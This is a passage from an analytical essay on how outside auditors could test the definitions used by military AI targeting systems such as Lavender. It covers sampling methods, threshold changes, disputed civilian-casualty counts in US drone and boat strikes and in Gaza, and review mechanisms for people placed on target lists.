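| Cooks, drivers and clerks for the armed wing | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Police officers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil defence workers | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Police officers and civil defence workers account for 23 of the 30 people who fit neither definition. If such workers make up 2% of the people outside both definitions, random mistakes would have put about one of them among the 30. The system therefore seems to follow a third rule, broader than either definition, which nobody may have written down.

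Estimates for small groups are imprecise. The sample includes 14 police officers, which implies about 1,400 on the full list, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 700 to 2,100. A role that doesn't appear in the sample at all could still make up about 1% of the list, or 300 people.

### Why the auditor needs unflagged people too

The auditor needs to know what share of each group the system flags, and a sample of flagged people cannot show this. The 110 support workers might be nearly all of the organization's cooks and drivers, or a small fraction that the system flagged by accident.

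In the invented territory, the system flags 80% of fighters (16,000 of 20,000), 73% of support workers (11,000 of 15,000) and 0.3% of everyone else. It flags support workers such as cooks almost as often as fighters, which is much stronger evidence of a wide definition than the precision figures. Checking the unflagged files also shows how many fighters the system misses, which matters to the soldiers and civilians those fighters might attack.

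Random sampling works badly here because so few unflagged people are fighters. The auditor could instead read 500 files from the 20,000 people who scored just below the threshold and 1,000 from the other 950,000. If 75 of the first group and one of the second are fighters, the estimate is 3,000 plus 950 missed fighters. But the 950 comes from a single file, and the true number in that group could be from a few dozen to more than 5,000.

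A cheaper method is to start with people whose work is already known from sources the system doesn't use, such as interviews with prisoners. The auditor could check how many of 200 fighters, 200 cooks and drivers, and 200 teachers the system flagged. These people may be easier to identify than most, so the shares flagged are approximate, but the difference between cooks and teachers should still be obvious.

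### Wrong definition or poor sorting

A system built to find members of an armed group can flag the group's cooks because its makers taught it that cooks are members. It may instead have learned to look only for fighters, and confused cooks with them because they use the same phones and buildings. The training labels help to separate these explanations. If most cooks in the training data are labeled "member", the definition is at fault. If most are labeled "not a member" and the system flags cooks anyway, its features or threshold are the more likely cause, and rewriting the codebook won't help.

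The same check could largely settle the claim about Lavender's training data. Someone with access to the labels could count how many civil defence workers the data team had marked as operatives.

Boundary cases work best in pairs that differ in one fact. The auditor might submit a file on an unarmed cook, then the same file with an added sentence about the rifle his commander expects him to use. If the system applies the narrow definition, its answer should change. For a language model that reads the codebook, the auditor can also attach the definitions to the wrong category names, as Mishra and colleagues did. Neither test suits a system whose only inputs are phone records, because those records don't state a person's job.

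A system that matches the reviewers' answers may not be applying their definition. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) argues that a language model can reach the right label by detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. The paper cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the two people were. The model's ratings correlated with the humans' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both the model and the humans had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

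Pita's remedy is to test each clause of a definition separately, require a passage of text as evidence for each answer, and combine the answers by a stated rule. Reviewers in an audit should do the same. A reviewer who must cite a passage showing that a man prepares attacks can't rely on his living near people who do.

### When reviewers disagree or the evidence is missing

Two reviewers should label each file separately. If they disagree, a third decides without seeing their answers, and the auditor reports how often they disagree. Disagreement concentrated on one role usually means the definition is unclear for that role, so the auditor should also send those files to the definition owner.

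Some files will remain doubtful. Suppose that for 20 of the 110 support workers, nobody can tell whether the group has armed them and expects them to fight. Precision under the narrow definition is 53% if none of the 20 are fighters, 60% if all of them are, and 57% if they are left out. The draft codebook treats doubtful people as civilians, so the auditor should report 53% as the main figure, along with the full range of 53% to 60%. Sampling error widens that range to roughly 48% to 66%.

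If the unit cannot produce a file, the auditor should count it as missing instead of drawing another name. Files may disappear because they held little evidence, and replacing them would make the list look better than it is. A large number of missing files is itself a serious finding, because nobody can now say why the army flagged those people.

Reviewers' standards can also drift over a long run of doubtful files, as those of Levari's participants did. Planting files with agreed answers throughout the work would reveal the drift.

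### Finding an unrecorded change of threshold

If the system stores every score, the auditor can find the lowest score it flagged each day. Suppose the recorded threshold is 0.70, but on four days in March the system flagged people who scored 0.61. Someone lowered the threshold on those days without recording it. Comparing the dates with the unit's daily target numbers would show whether this happened when names ran short, as B. described with Lavender.

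Retraining complicates an audit because it changes the scores. The auditor then has to run the archived versions of the model on a fixed set of files. If the unit has deleted the old models or overwritten the scores, no later audit can rule out a change in the definition, so an army has to order its units to keep both before anyone asks for them.

### Counting the dead by the same rule

When an army counts whom a strike has killed, the count can't reveal that a category has widened if the army sorts the dead by that same category.

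The best-known example comes from the American drone campaign against al-Qaeda. In the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) reported that President Obama had accepted a disputed method of counting civilian deaths. According to several officials, the method in effect treated every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death.

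Suppose a strike kills one named target, six unidentified men, two women and a child. Under the reported rule, three of the ten dead are civilians. If the unidentified men count as civilians until evidence shows otherwise, nine are. The people who chose the target have little reason to look for evidence that would clear six men whose names they don't know, so the count of three is likely to go uncorrected. The category is also vague. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan the equivalent term could cover anyone from 15 to 70.

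Counterterrorism officials defended the method to Becker and Shane as simple logic, since people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative are probably up to no good. Even if that is true of most of them, counting them all as militants can hide civilian deaths. If 70% of such men are militants, the figures leave out three civilians for every ten men killed. Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said in 2011 that a year of strikes had killed no noncombatants, but three former senior intelligence officials told the reporters they did not believe the number could be so low. Another official said the people counting the corpses were not really sure who the dead were.

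The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, later denied that the government deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) also said that the civilian figures included deaths for which there was too little evidence to call the person a combatant, which is the opposite of the reported method. Both accounts could be accurate if the method changed between 2012 and 2016, or if the CIA's practice differed from the method behind the published totals. The newspaper had several sources for its claim but named none of them, and the government released no individual cases that would let anyone check its denial.

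For 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, the government counted 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths, while outside organisations' estimates ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. ODNI attributed the gap partly to militant propaganda and the government's better intelligence. It also said the government might know that some of the dead whom others counted as civilians were combatants, and it listed signs that someone belonged to an armed group, such as doing work for it that soldiers usually do for a state. The two sides may have agreed about what some of the dead did but disagreed about whether it made them combatants. The totals alone do not show how much of the gap this explains. The government's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reports finding no such discrepancies for 2016.

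#### No civilians on the boats

The boat strikes raise the same problem. Southern Command assessed that none of its operations in 2025 had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties, according to the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the strikes killed more than 120 people that year.

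The count of zero civilian casualties follows almost automatically from the definition. The department's rules define a civilian casualty as the death or injury of civilians "who are protected as such", so the count excludes anyone the military regards as a lawful target. The standard of proof has a similar effect, because it requires that a person was more likely than not a civilian, which can't be shown for someone about whom nothing is known. New evidence is also scarce. According to the Lead Inspector General, the Coast Guard searched for survivors after ten strikes up to June 2026 and recovered one living person and two bodies.

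Turse quotes an official who called the annual report a "total whitewash". He adds that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking. If that account is right, the military had information that could have cast doubt on the category, though "may have been" would not meet the report's standard of proof.

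Outside evidence sometimes changes an official count. The Department of War had already acknowledged that an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. It reports that civil society groups then supplied new information, and the military re-examined its footage and carried out more interviews. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had killed a third civilian, a teenage male.

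### An Israeli database set against the death toll

A list of named fighters is a better check than a commander's estimate, because each name needs some evidence. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from such a list. Israeli military intelligence had recorded 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025, it considered 7,330 certainly dead and 1,570 probably dead, a total of 8,900. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths.

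The calculation is a subtraction, so the result depends on how many of the dead were militants. The last two rows below use figures that Israeli military officials had given earlier.

| Militants assumed killed | Basis | Civilians' share of 53,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Named and certainly dead | 86% |
| 8,900 | Named and certainly or probably dead | 83% |
| 17,000 | Southern Command's estimate in late 2024, without names | 68% |
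| 20,000 | The outgoing chief of staff's claim in January 2025 | 62% |

According to +972 Magazine, the older estimates relied largely on commanders' statements about how many "terrorists" their troops had killed. One officer testified that the battalion had recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, though all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A security official confirmed that the method of counting had changed. Switching from commanders' estimates to named individuals therefore roughly halved the count of dead militants.

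The 83% figure has several weaknesses. The database leaves out fighters the army could not identify by name, people who fought without joining either group, and political officials, whom Israel also considers targets. If 5,000 such people had died, the civilian share would be 74%, or slightly higher if political officials count as civilians. But studies suggest that the health ministry's total is too low, which could raise the share. The journalists saw numbers but no names or supporting intelligence, and they could not verify the captured documents that the army based the list on, according to their sources.

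The share of civilians among the dead also does not measure errors in target selection, because many civilians died from being near someone or something the army meant to hit. A system that identified fighters perfectly could still produce a very high civilian share if each strike killed a family. The share is therefore weak evidence of how Lavender defined an operative.

The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply, in the summer of 2025, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no others. This reversal weakens the denial but doesn't show what the right numbers are. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports a later count by the conflict monitor ACLED, which implied an even higher civilian share for the six months from March 2025. Because that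 count covers a different period, it supports the general finding that most of those killed were civilians more than it supports the specific figure of 83%.

An auditor inside the army could learn far more from the same database by matching it with Lavender's output. If only half of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were among the database's 47,653 names, either their categories would differ or one of them would be very inaccurate. The test would work only if nobody had used Lavender's ratings to compile the database.

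### Who could carry out such an audit

Inspectors general have the clearance and legal authority to test a definition, but they have so far published little that would do so. The Lead Inspector General took the number of boat strikes from public statements because Southern Command said it could not provide a full count for publication. Most of the information from agencies in the Lead Inspector General's report is unverified, and the inspectors completed no oversight reports on the campaign between April and June 2026.

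On 11 May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a more searching inquiry on its own initiative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026). The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) aims to determine whether the military followed its six-phase targeting process. Vestner's *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024) describes the phases as the commander's aims, the development and vetting of targets, the choice of weapons, the decision, the attack and an assessment of the results. The inspector general's office told CBS News that it was not examining whether the strikes were legal. A unit could follow all six phases correctly while using a definition that is far too wide. But the evaluators could still ask which written rule the vetters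 applied, because the vetting phase should lead them to the files and the office may revise its objective.

Legislators can check official figures when they see the underlying data. According to a 2024 Israel Hayom report cited by +972 Magazine, several members of the Israeli parliament's foreign affairs and defence committee doubted the army's figures for militants killed, examined its data, and concluded that it had inflated the number to produce a ratio of two civilians to one militant. American committees receive the annual casualty report, but they have nothing to recheck when the total is zero. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Committee staff with clearance could go further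 and ask for 300 files.

Courts can force a government to release facts, though usually only after a long delay. The Israeli state disclosed how many Gazans it had detained as "unlawful combatants" only in response to petitions to the High Court. In the United States, the ACLU's case over the boat strikes has lasted a year, and the watchdog group American Oversight has sued for other records of the campaign. Judges rarely have the staff to draw and label a sample, but they could appoint an expert to do so.

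Outside experts with security clearances would be both independent and technically skilled. One model is Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who sees secret material and publishes reports on how officials use their powers. There seems to be no public example of a government giving such a person access to a military targeting classifier.

Weapons reviews happen too early to catch most changes in how a system defines its targets. The first Additional Protocol requires its members to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful, and the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets. Even if it does, the review happens before the army uses the system, and relabelling the training data a year later may not trigger another.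 Governments seldom publish the results of these reviews.

The most promising arrangement is probably for an inspector general to hire outside statisticians and lawyers, get them clearance, and send the full results to a legislative committee. The team must be able to run the system itself, because it can't audit the classifier from documents alone.

### Can the people on the list object?

An audit finds patterns across a list, but a person on that list wants to know about their own file, and someone in detention at least has time to ask. +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* describes Abeer Ghaban, whom soldiers arrested at a checkpoint in Gaza in December 2023. During her interrogation she realised that the army had confused her husband, a farmer, with a Hamas member of the same name. A soldier compared photographs and admitted the mistake, but the army held her for another six weeks.

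Israel detained about 6,000 Gazans under its unlawful combatants law in the first 19 months of the war. The military intelligence database listed 1,450 captured members of the two groups' military wings, or about one in four of the detainees. The law also covers people who took part in hostile acts without belonging to a group, so some of the other three quarters could still fall under it. The army said the figures were wrong and that most detainees were members of "terrorist organizations", a phrase that could include Hamas's civilian wing.

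The army also says that a judge reviews every permanent detention order, and again every six months. According to +972 Magazine, these hearings last a few minutes, rely on secret evidence and almost always end in an extension, and a detainee can go 75 days without a lawyer. Israel nevertheless released more than 2,500 of these detainees outside any prisoner exchange, partly because its prisons were full. Even if the reviews were poor, the army could still correct a mistaken detention by releasing the person.

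An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form in 2004. She sued in 2006, and in 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records. Travellers can now ask the Department of Homeland Security to review their cases, and American citizens can learn whether they are on the No Fly List, but they are not always told why.

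People on a list of targets have had no comparable success. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen, asked a court to review the government's reported decision to kill his son. Judge Bates, who had rejected "support" as a ground for detention the year before, dismissed the case, ruling that the father had no standing to sue and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. An American drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera, sued after leaked slides suggested that an American program had used his phone and travel records to identify him as a likely al-Qaeda courier. A judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because Zaidan could only speculate that he was on a kill list.

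A right to object is of little use to a person whose first notice may be the strike. The review has to take place beforehand, and someone else has to argue that the person doesn't meet the definition. British courts already use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in hearings on secret evidence. After seeing the evidence, they normally can't discuss it with the person they represent. This restriction is a serious handicap for a detainee, but a target loses nothing by it because nobody could safely consult a target anyway.

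The Obama administration's weekly meetings on whom to kill had some features of such a review. Becker and Shane report that more than 100 officials joined by video to examine suspected militants in Yemen and Somalia, and that participants openly challenged the evidence. "If I open a gate and you drive through it, am I a facilitator?" one asked. Approving a name could take five or six sessions, and suspects came off the list if they no longer seemed to pose an imminent threat. But all the participants worked for the government, and a review by name could not protect unidentified men who happened to be near a target.

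Like outside approval of a new definition, this review would delay planned attacks but not soldiers' response to an attack. If the list is too long for anyone to argue every case, the advocate could argue only the cases of people in roles that an audit has found doubtful, such as police officers and drivers. The army could hold off attacking those people until the advocate has replied.

### What no audit can decide

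The audit of the invented army cannot determine whether the law should treat a cook as a fighter, so Krebsbach and the ICRC could accept all its numbers and still disagree about how many people are on the list by mistake.

More data would not make the definitions agree, because the law leaves room for judgement. Vestner points out that the law often relies on what a reasonable commander would decide, while a computer needs fixed parameters. Someone therefore has to choose one reading of the law when building the system. An auditor can identify that reading and count the people it affects, but a legislature, a court or the parties to a treaty must decide whether it is acceptable.
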